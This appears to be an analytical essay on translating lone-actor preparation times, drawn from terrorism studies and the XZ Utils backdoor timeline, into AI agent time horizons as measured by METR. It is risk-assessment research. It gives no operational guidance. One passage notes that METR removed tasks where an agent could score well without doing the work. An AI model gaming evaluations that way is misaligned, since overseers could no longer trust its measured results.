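# Converting human preparation time into task time for AI agents

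## What preparation time, task time and agent run time measure

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. People who want to know what such agents can do, including what harm they could do, often compare them with humans, and time is a common measure. There is much older evidence on what one human can do alone, including research on lone actors (people who carry out an attack or some other serious act with no organisation behind them). This research often reports how long the person prepared, in weeks, months or years.

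Using the older evidence to judge the newer systems requires converting human time into agent run time. If a lone person needed two years for some act, how long a run by one AI agent does that correspond to? The units have to be defined first, because "two years" could describe very different amounts of human work, and the length of a "run" is just as loosely defined.

### Span, effort and waiting

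The preparation span is the calendar time from a person's first preparatory act to the final one. Effort hours are the hours the person worked within that span. For example, someone who gave a project ten hours a week for two years would have worked about 1,000 hours (104 weeks times ten is 1,040), or 6% of the 17,520 hours in the span. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours, so this effort equals roughly six full-time months.

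The ten hours a week are an assumption, and the effort estimate depends heavily on it. A person working full time would have put in about 4,000 effort hours over the same span, and a person working two hours a week about 200. So a record that gives only the span leaves the effort uncertain by a factor of about twenty, even before AI is considered.

Waiting time is the part of a span in which other people, institutions or physical processes set the pace, as when a person waits for a delivery, a decision on an application or the end of a course. Waiting can overlap with effort, since a person can work on one thing while waiting for another. Effort and waiting together do not fill the span. Most of the two years in the example goes to sleep, a paid job, other interests and perhaps long periods of doubt.

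An agent shortens some of these components much more than others. It has no job and does not sleep, so the idle part largely disappears. If it also does the 1,040 hours of work in a tenth of the time, the work takes 104 hours, or a little over four days. But if 20 weeks of the original span were waits that had to happen one after another, the total is still almost 21 weeks. Making the agent another ten times faster would save less than four more days.

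Human task time, which is easy to confuse with effort, is how long a skilled person takes to complete a given task. Effort hours are the time one particular person spent, and that person may have been an amateur who learned the subject along the way and spent months on ideas that failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR pays to establish task times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they are asked to work as fast as they can. They might need only 200 hours for work that took an amateur 1,000. Effort hours can also be lower than task time, because METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, while someone who has worked on a project for two years already knows it well.

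Even for well-defined tasks, human task time is an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the results by 28–47%. An estimate pieced together from a lone actor's biography must be more uncertain than one from timed experiments under common instructions.

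Many hours of work also don't always add up to a long task. METR uses "task" only for a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much real preparation may consist of small errands, with only a few stretches in which each step depends on everything before it. For conversion, 1,000 effort hours of errands are very different from 1,000 hours on a single problem with interdependent steps.

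### How an agent instance runs

An agent instance is a single run of an AI model with tools, from launch to end, including any notes or summaries it carries forward. In each step, the software around the model gives it a text, and the model writes a continuation. If the continuation includes a request to use a tool, such as to run a program or open a file, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent.

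Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. OpenAI includes the earlier messages and tool calls in each new prompt, so the prompt keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up the window.

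This rereading matters for anyone counting work in tokens. If each step of an agent's run adds 1,000 tokens, the text is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has read about 20 million tokens because it rereads the whole text at each step (1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2). Providers can reuse much of the earlier computation and charge less for it. Still, two accurate reports of "tokens used" for this run could differ a hundredfold, depending on whether they count each token once or every time the model reads it.

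*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, compares three remedies for a full context window: deleting old tool results, keeping notes outside the context, and compaction. In compaction, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes it, a model reads the entire history and replaces all the earlier turns with a summary. The summary loses detail, but it lets the instance carry on. It remains the same instance however many times its history is compacted, much as a project remains the same project when a new person takes it over from written notes.

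An operator can also start many instances at once. Whenever METR tests a model, it launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory should finish in about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and human reviewers have to check suspicious runs. The extra time is waiting time as defined above, and it arises even in an organisation whose business is running agents.

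Some of these quantities resemble something in human work and some do not.

| On the agent's side | Nearest human counterpart | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One round of looking, deciding and acting | One step may hold a single command or a whole program |
| Token | A word read or written | The model reads the same words again at every step |
| Context window | What a person can keep in mind | The limit is exact, and text outside it has no effect |
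| Compaction | Handover notes | Nothing survives except the summary and any saved files |
| Tool call | Using a computer | Very little: a slow program is slow for both |
| Clock time | Time at the desk | No nights or weekends, and the speed depends on the provider |
| Parallel copies | None | A lone person can recruit helpers but cannot duplicate himself |

Clock time in the table means the elapsed real time of an agent's run. The table leaves out learning, which agents do in a weaker form. A person gains new skills over two years, but an ordinary agent run doesn't change the model, so the instance has to keep whatever it finds out in its context or notes.

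### The time horizon

A time horizon is the human task time at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs.

An AI system's time horizon is measured in human task time, though the name can suggest the time the AI takes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's remark that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines *p*(*t*) as the probability that a given AI system succeeds on a task with human time *t*. Provided that *p* falls steadily as *t* rises, the horizon at success rate *q* is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = *q*. This definition doesn't include the time the AI takes, which Nguyen and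 Fithian explicitly say they ignore.

An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in an hour or two. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. But an agent with a twenty-minute horizon could also run for a week without making progress.

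The example's 1,040 hours are far outside the range of these measurements. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite behind its chart, and 1,040 hours is 65 times that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the work for METR. Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

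Adding more long tasks would not remove every difficulty. Writing for METR, one of the original work's main authors asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or a person who gets none. He sees no right answer, because METR's tasks had no such exchanges with a human. He adds that most human work lasting months involves collaboration. The lone actor is an easier case here than the ordinary employee, since a project that one person carried out alone is closer to METR's self-contained tasks.

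### Why human time would go on the axis

A damage distribution gives the probability that an act causes at least a given amount of harm. Here it is conditional on the actor's time and resources, written P(*H* ≥ *h* | *t*, *r*), where *H* is the harm done, *h* is a threshold such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, *t* is the time the actor had and *r* is the actor's resources. With enough cases, one could draw one curve for people who prepared for weeks and another for people who prepared for years, and see how much more often the second group reached each level of harm.

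Human time is attractive as the axis mostly because only human actors have a long record. Agents able to work unaided for hours are only a few years old. If an assessor could convert an agent run into a number of human months, he could use the corresponding human curve instead of waiting for agents to build up their own record.

Converting human preparation time into task time works only if time measures the same thing for humans and agents. In the human records, a long preparation may reflect a large amount of work, a hard problem, a slow supplier or an indecisive person, and it also gives others more time to notice. A fast agent might do the same amount of work without any of those other causes of delay, and without giving others as much time to notice.

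### Conversion by difficulty, by duration and by cost

"This agent does a month of human work in a day" is a claim about duration that assumes success and omits cost. Whether the agent can do the task, how long it would take and what it would cost each need a separate conversion. For duration and cost, the result is an exchange rate, the ratio between human hours and an agent quantity (clock hours, tokens, steps or dollars) for the same piece of work. For difficulty, the result is a probability of success.

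Nguyen and Fithian offer the most explicit conversion by difficulty. METR's standard method assumes that every doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and let the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine the shape of the relationship:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the ability of the system, *β* is a positive constant shared by all systems, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The fitted *f* is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even within software, where the data are best, an extra hour of human time does not add a fixed amount of difficulty.

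The differences between kinds of work are larger. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 25% for writing code for inference and serving stacks (the software that runs finished models) to 79% for monitoring training runs. A lone actor's 1,000 hours would normally include several kinds of work, and the outcome could depend on the one the agent does worst.

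Few published figures exist for converting by duration, although it looks simpler. METR does not report exact run times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. Its phrase "several times faster" also covers only the tasks that agents completed, presumably the ones that suited them. The ratio applies only to effort; waiting takes an agent as long as it takes a person, unless the agent can avoid the wait or start several waits together.

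METR (2026) has proposed a cost measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human only on budgets below that. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000, even though METR had spent more than $10,000 on the runs.

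At the same wage of $150 an hour, $3,000 converts to 20 human hours. METR considers this conversion awkward when experiments account for much of the cost, and here they accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Computing time for experiments is then counted as "hours" that no person worked. The method also requires the two curves to cross, so if agents stop falling behind at large budgets, there is no expenditure horizon to report. The two-year project in the example is worth $156,000 at $150 an hour, and these results give no reason to think that an agent with that budget would equal the person.

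Duration and cost also depend on how often the agent fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and somebody can recognise a success, an operator needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is two at 50% and four at 25%. Running the attempts one after another multiplies both the elapsed time and the cost, while running them in parallel mainly multiplies the cost. But attempts at the same task are often far from independent. METR examined how an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. Human hours can't be converted into agent run time or cost for tasks in the last group, because the agent never completed them.

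## Case records of how long lone actors prepared

For lone actors, the human time to be converted into agent run time usually comes from terrorism research. A few teams have used court documents, biographies and news reports to try to date the steps each person took before an attack. Their results range from under a week to four years. Preparation times do vary that much between people, but part of the range comes from disagreement about which act counts as the first step.

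### Where preparation starts and ends

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study, with 198 variables coded for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. The researchers began with 119 cases that an earlier team had collected, ranked them by how much information there was about the run-up to the attack, kept 43 and added 12. They had police files for only five cases, all Dutch. For the rest they relied on news reports, biographies and, where they could get them, sentencing documents.

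The dataset records time in months before the attack, or before the arrest if the police stepped in first. Planning means choosing a target and working out what to do, while preparation means practical steps such as acquiring equipment, raising money or asking for help. The dataset has separate dates for the intent to attack and for leakage, the field's term for letting others know, deliberately or not, about one's violent views or plans. Anyone who takes a "preparation time" from this dataset has to choose whether to count from when the person formed the intent, began planning or took the first practical step.

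Sources sometimes gave the exact day of an activity, but more often they gave a range, such as "between 6 and 12 months" before the attack. In those cases Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date, which makes the spans longer. Where sources disagreed, the team looked at which version appeared most often and then at how reliable each source was. The first author did all the coding, and the team did not formally test whether a second coder would reach the same answers.

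Even police investigation files often don't show how long an attacker planned. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), published by the FBI, relied almost exclusively on such files for 63 American attackers, and two researchers coded each case independently. They found some evidence of planning in every case but could establish how long it had lasted in only 34. Planning is mostly thinking, and they often couldn't tell when it had begun. Their definition of planning also includes the decision to use violence.

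Larger datasets contain less information about time. The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project covered 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, describe its 98 plots, 72 of which led to an attack, and analyse 120 of the people involved. They count pairs and trios as lone actors, and these account for 19 of the plots. Their analysis gives no preparation times. They tried to establish when leakage occurred, but the information was missing or unclear in too many cases. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, coded 183 American offenders, but recorded only whether each behaviour was present or absent. These datasets are useful for judging how common a behaviour was, but not how long it took.

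### From days to years

Schuurman and colleagues found that most elements of planning and preparation began months or years before the attack. They charted the average durations but describe them as suggestive because many dates were missing or doubtful. Attackers chose their targets late, often after starting practical preparation. Threats to the intended target also came fairly late, 5.2 months before the attack on average.

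*Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) gives more exact figures. It covers 33 of the same 55 cases, dating from 1986 to 2015, and compares two types of person. The 23 "autonomous" actors were well integrated into a radical movement and moved towards violence gradually. The 10 "volatile" actors were impulsive, often had serious criminal records, and never won the trust of the radicals they knew.

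| What began | Autonomous (23 people): average months before attack or arrest | Volatile (10 people): average months before attack or arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of violent convictions | 78 | 31 |
| Leakage of a specific intent | 53 | 7 |
| Practical preparation | 48 | 4 |
| Intent to attack | 30 | 16 |
| Efforts to keep the plan secret | 18 | 0.1 |
| Planning | 10 | 4 |

On average, practical preparation began twelve times as early in one group as in the other. If every case had a date, the average for all 33 people would be about 35 months, which describes neither group well. The group averages may not describe individuals well either, and Lindekilde and colleagues give no medians or ranges to check this. For example, nine people who prepared for two weeks and one who prepared for three years would also average about four months.

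Members of the autonomous group, oddly, leaked a specific intent to attack an average of 23 months before they formed one. This is probably due to missing data. Each average probably covers only the people for whom that date was available, so the difference between two rows isn't meaningful. It is less strange that preparation came before intent. Schuurman and colleagues think that many lone actors want to do "something" and begin gathering the means before they give much thought to what it will be. A few also had military training, which can put the first apparent step many years before any plan.

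The comparison has other weaknesses. Nine of the ten volatile actors were Islamists, while most of the autonomous ones came from the far right or the anti-abortion movement, and a disproportionate number were from the United States. Lindekilde and colleagues argue that ties to a radical movement explain the differences better than ideology or geography does, but they call their study exploratory and say more cases are needed. Earlier arrests probably don't explain the volatile group's short preparation, because similar shares of each group carried out an attack (60% of volatile actors and 65% of autonomous ones).

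The attackers in the FBI's cases prepared much faster. Silver and colleagues report that 77% planned for a week or longer, but only 46% spent a week or longer on practical preparation. According to Police1, a trade website for police officers, most planned for less than two months, and the slower preparers took up to a year. These times would be even shorter if the team had included attacks that looked like spontaneous reactions, such as fights that escalated. The attackers also differ from those in the terrorism datasets. Where the FBI could identify an attacker's main grievance, about half the time it was over a personal relationship or a job.

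*Lone-Actor Terrorism* by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder (not the European project's paper of the same title) reviews 109 sources and concludes that lone actors generally plan at length. One study it covers found that 63% of 35 American lone actors did so. Another, of 264 American incidents, found that the time between first preparatory act and arrest was longer for lone actors than for members of groups.

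Anders Breivik, one of the review's cases, killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He claimed that he had thought about his plot for almost a decade and had planned it directly for at least a year. An assessor could record his preparation time as ten years or as one, depending on the starting point, and both figures rely on his own account.

### What the months contain

None of these studies reports hours of effort. They record when an activity began, sometimes how long it lasted, and often only whether it happened. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for converting these spans into work, because knowing the hours could change even the ranking of cases. One hour a week for four years and twelve hours a week for four months both come to about 208 hours, so the autonomous group's 48 months might contain no more work than the volatile group's four.

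The activities reported in the studies suggest that many spans contained little work. In the sample of 55, roughly a third of the people took some relevant training and a third practised by themselves, although information on each was missing in about 30% of cases. In the same sample, 38% went to look at a target, 13% tried to raise extra money, and 11% found a remote place to prepare. A person could do most of these things in days or weeks.

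Acquisition dates can also mislead, because some people already owned what they used, for a hobby or for other reasons. Only 47% of the most common type of equipment was bought for an attack. Dating preparation from the first purchase could therefore overstate how long it took.

Deciding seems to have taken some of the time, though nobody knows how much. Schuurman and colleagues found that 36% considered more than one target and that 60% took account of constraints, such as how accessible a target was or whether friends and relatives might be there. In 44% of cases, a clear trigger event preceded planning. They infer that an intention to commit violence, or a belief that it is justified, is unlikely to be enough to start planning. If so, some of these people held violent intentions for months without acting on them, and those months count towards the time since intent. In 47% of cases, the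 team saw no sign of a quiet period between the end of preparation and the attack. In the others, the data were missing or the police had arrested the person first.

Preparation took place alongside ordinary life. Adding up the figures that Clemmow and colleagues give for their 183 offenders, about a third were unemployed and 28% had children. Among the adults in the FBI's sample, about as many had a job as did not, and all eight attackers under 18 were in school. Many of the autonomous actors also kept up everyday political activism while they plotted, which makes it even harder to tell which hours to count as preparation. A meeting might have been part of the plot or something they would have attended anyway.

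In the sample of 55, 16% of the lone actors had help with planning and 29% with preparation. The record leaves out helpers' hours, so a short span can involve more work than its length suggests, while a long one can include idle time.

Most of these people were not skilled either. Schuurman and colleagues conclude that most were neither highly lethal nor stealthy, and that they chose simple attacks or were capable of nothing else. In the European data, 76% of plots killed nobody and 58% injured nobody. When someone takes three years to prepare a simple attack that fails, hesitation and a full-time job are more plausible explanations than three years of hard work. Breivik spent years on his attack, as did Ted Kaczynski, who killed three Americans between 1978 and 1995, but the researchers treat both men as atypical.

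### The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021–2024

Digital projects can leave a much better record of dates. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that volunteers develop and most Linux systems include. In early 2024 someone added a backdoor (a hidden way into other people's computers) to it, and the project's public archives show when each contribution arrived.

An account in the name of Jia Tan, opened in 2021, sent its first contribution to the XZ Utils mailing list on 29 October of that year. Its contributions became regular over the following year. They were ordinary, useful work, and Lasse Collin, the project's long-standing maintainer, gradually gave the account more responsibility. It published its first release of the software in March 2023. It added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, and releases containing it followed on 24 February and 9 March. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found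 the backdoor by accident and announced it publicly on 29 March. By then the affected releases had mostly reached only test and development versions of Linux, and nobody has documented a break-in that used them.

The span from first contribution to discovery is 882 days, or 29 months. For 847 of those days the account appeared to be a normal volunteer. The final phase took the remaining 35 days, 4% of the total.

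Even with exact dates, deciding when preparation began is a matter of judgement. A strict count could include only the five weeks after the hidden code went in. Some changes from the summer of 2023 look like groundwork in hindsight, and counting from them would make the final phase about nine months long. Counting from the first contribution assumes that the account's owner meant harm from the beginning, which is plausible but unproven.

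The archives show when each contribution arrived and how large it was, but not how many hours it took, and a short change may take ten minutes or a week of testing. The account's owner had to wait for another person to review the contributions and come to trust the owner, which probably took up much of the span. In 2022, other accounts pressed Collin to hand over some of his work. If the same people were behind those accounts, the attacker had some influence over the pace.

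It is also unknown whether Jia Tan was one person. Many security researchers suspect a state-backed team, mainly because the operation was carried out so patiently, but no one has publicly established who was responsible. If it was a team, the case is not direct evidence of what a lone actor can do in 29 months, and any conversion into effort hours has to allow for several people working at once, perhaps on other projects as well.

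### Which cases reach the records

The public knows about the XZ Utils operation because Freund happened to notice something. Any similar operation that has never been discovered is missing from every dataset, however long its preparation lasted. The terrorism records have the same problem in several forms.

In the sample of 55 lone actors, 26% never carried out an attack because the police arrested them in the advanced stages of preparation, so their recorded preparation time ends at the arrest. If a plan needed three years and the police made the arrest after two, the recorded time is two years. Statisticians call this censoring and usually treat such a span as a minimum, but the published averages combine interrupted spans with completed ones.

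Ellis and colleagues point out that public sources often omit plots altogether when the person gave up or the authorities intervened early. Someone who prepared for three years and then gave up usually leaves no record. The records therefore can't show what share of people who prepare for a given time go on to act.

Leakage adds to the distortion because it was common. Of the 55 people, 86% told others about their extreme convictions, 58% gave someone the impression they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and 26% revealed a specific intention. Leakage typically began years before the attack. Only 26% took measures to keep the plot secret. During planning and preparation, 49% had contact with the authorities, often over something unrelated, and the authorities already suspected 27% of involvement in terrorism.

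Each extra month of preparation gives other people another chance to notice and report a lone actor. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of being stopped is 5% a month. A one-month plan would then end in an attack 95% of the time, a one-year plan 54% of the time, and a four-year plan 9% of the time. If equal numbers of people started one-month and four-year plans, the one-month plans would produce about eleven times as many completed attacks. A researcher who looked only at completed attacks would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone prepares for years.

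The real rate is unknown and must vary widely between people, but the European data fit this pattern. The type of plot that required the most preparation led to an attack in 45% of cases, while the simplest types did so in 92% or more. Ellis and colleagues suggest that detection partly explains the difference. Technical failure probably contributes too.

However, leakage can also make recorded preparation longer. Researchers date the start from traces, and someone who talks to friends and posts online leaves early traces. If a person tells nobody, the record may begin with his first purchase, even if he had already been planning for two years. Choosing well-documented cases could also make recorded preparation longer, since people who prepare for a long time and talk about it give journalists and courts more to write about. This selection may partly explain why the European project found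 leakage in 46% of its cases, against 86% in a sample selected for rich information, though differences in definition could also contribute.

Severity also affects which cases are included. The 63 attacks in the FBI study killed more people on average than the 97 that Silver and colleagues left out, mostly for lack of adequate files. In the 33-case comparison, the slower, autonomous group also killed more people per attack, though two exceptionally deadly members account for much of the difference.

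Arrests and missing plots make the typical preparation look shorter than it was, while the earliest-date rule and the preference for well-documented cases make it look longer. Nobody can correct the published averages without knowing how large these biases are, and I would not trust the averages to within a factor of two.

The evidence is thinnest for careful and skilled people, who are the closest human counterparts to a capable AI agent. The datasets contain only a handful of them. In the European data, the authorities prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with military training or experience, compared with 36% of those planned by others. Schuurman and colleagues add that lone actors who avoid leakage and protect their plans are among the most dangerous and may be the hardest to find.

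## Timed experiments that express AI ability in human hours

Timed experiments directly measure how many hours a person works on a task, which case records rarely show. They cover only tasks with a clear end point, mostly in software. An experimenter gives the same tasks to skilled people and AI agents, times the people, and counts how often the agents succeed. METR turns the two sets of results into a time horizon, and most published figures for AI ability in human hours come from METR or reanalyses of its data.

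### From timed attempts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts with tasks that a program can score automatically. METR's original set combined three collections, whose tasks vary widely in length. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, one collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The remaining tasks come from HCAST. One of Kwa, West and colleagues' longer tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

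Nguyen and Fithian report that METR first has software engineers attempt each task, typically timing about four attempts. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and a fourth gives up after 5. The human task time is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or 3.3 hours, and the fourth person's 5 hours don't count. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead.

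The agents then get the same instructions and attempt each task alone several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent would get the same result in every run on about 60% of its tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so METR learns more from a new task than from another run of an old one.

The last step is to fit a curve for each AI system:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*

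Because this formula uses log₂ *t*, the log-odds, in natural logarithms, fall by the same amount, *β*, each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian later replaced log₂ *t* with their conversion function *f*. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

A small invented example shows how the fit works. An agent attempts four tasks 20 times each.

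| Human task time | Successes in 20 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 1 to 3 |

Whenever the human time quadruples, the odds fall to a third, so the curve fits these numbers exactly. With *t* in minutes, *β* is 0.549 and *α* is 4.34. The horizon at any success rate *q* follows from turning the equation round:

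*t* = 2^((*α* − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *β*)

If the agent must succeed 50% of the time, the logarithm of the odds is zero and its horizon is 2^(4.34 / 0.549), or 240 minutes. If it must succeed 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and its horizon is 42 minutes.

The gap can be wider for real systems. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

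The 80% figure also has a technical weakness, which is that better results on hard tasks can lower it. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, explains in a note for METR (2026) that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. Suppose a new version of the invented agent solves the 16-hour task in 10 runs out of 20 instead of 5, and does as well as before on the other three tasks. With an ordinary fit, its 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to about 9, but its 80% horizon drops from 42 minutes to 36. Kwa writes that a more flexible curve would be better, but that the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought and METR wanted a method people could easily understand.

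### Results up to November 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could get a good score without doing the work. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives six of these estimates, with METR's confidence intervals. The Claude models are from Anthropic and the others are from OpenAI.

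| Model | 50% horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | 50% horizon on the new tasks (minutes) | Interval on the new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on them although the model was the same. The software around the model has a smaller effect. When METR ran the old tasks on a different evaluation platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose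 from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes.

The intervals widen as models approach the limit of the task set. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." To find the upper end of the interval, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few remained. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

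The results also depend on choices in the analysis. Alexander Barry reports in another note for METR (2026) that in March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which is another reason to trust the 50% figures more.

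On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with a second, longer set of tasks, under a title that describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times since 2023 and since 2024, so the longer tasks show neither a sudden acceleration nor a collapse of the trend. But METR changed the tasks as well as testing newer models, so the increase from 12 hours in February to a week in November can't be attributed to model progress alone.

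The update also tested work that a program can't easily score, and there the models did worse. Newsroom America describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The report plausibly attributes the weaker results to how developers improve models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct results, and this is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm.

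Someone working alone on a project for months usually has to decide what to attempt, whether an approach is failing and when the result is good enough. A METR task gives the agent the goal and a fixed standard of success. This difference matters for conversion because an agent with a one-week horizon on such tasks could have a much shorter one on a project where choosing the goal is part of the work.

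### Whose hours the scale uses

METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project. Kwa, West and colleagues tested how much time this adds by giving outside contractors small pieces of work from METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the projects.

The same piece of work can therefore be a one-hour task or a ten-hour task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which strongly criticizes how people use METR's chart, Naam writes that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer. He adds that, by METR's own understanding, a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster.

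The contractor is probably the better comparison for an AI agent. An agent usually starts a task knowing a great deal about programming but nothing about the particular project, and Kwa, West and colleagues also suggest that their horizons correspond to the work of people with little context. A five-hour horizon then means five contractor hours, so an assessor who uses a maintainer's estimate of one hour as the task's length will overestimate the agent's chance of success.

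A lone actor who begins as a novice doesn't fit either description for long. At first he is slower than METR's contractors, because he lacks both general training and knowledge of the project. Towards the end, he may know his project better than any outsider could. In the earlier example of 1,040 effort hours, suppose he spends 640 hours learning what a professional already knows, the next 300 working at half a contractor's speed, and the last 100 working at five times a contractor's speed. A contractor would then need no time for the first part, 150 hours for the second and 500 for the third, a total of 650.

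The numbers are invented, but the total depends mostly on the speed assumed for the last tenth of the effort. If he is ten times as fast as a contractor by then, instead of five, the total is 1,150 hours, which is more than he actually worked. If he is no faster than the contractor, it is 250.

However, a ratio of five or more is probably too high for long tasks. The contractors in the experiment did small jobs, where getting to know the code could easily take longer than the job itself. On a task of several hundred hours, a contractor would learn the project along the way and lose time mainly at the beginning. The conversion should therefore add some hours for getting started and then treat contractors and maintainers as working at similar speeds, which would bring the total in the example much closer to 250 than to 1,150. Nobody has timed contractors and maintainers on long tasks to check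 this.

The hours also depend on the tools people had. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post on a different benchmark, points out that METR let the people it timed on RE-Bench use language models. This help makes people faster, which shortens the human time assigned to a task and lowers the time horizon of every agent tested on that task. Nobody in the lone-actor datasets, which end in 2015 or soon after, had such help. An hour of their work may therefore count for less than an hour on METR's scale, even if they were as skilled as the people METR timed.

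### How well human time tracks difficulty for AI

Converting through human time works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This is generally true of METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where their curve is flat.

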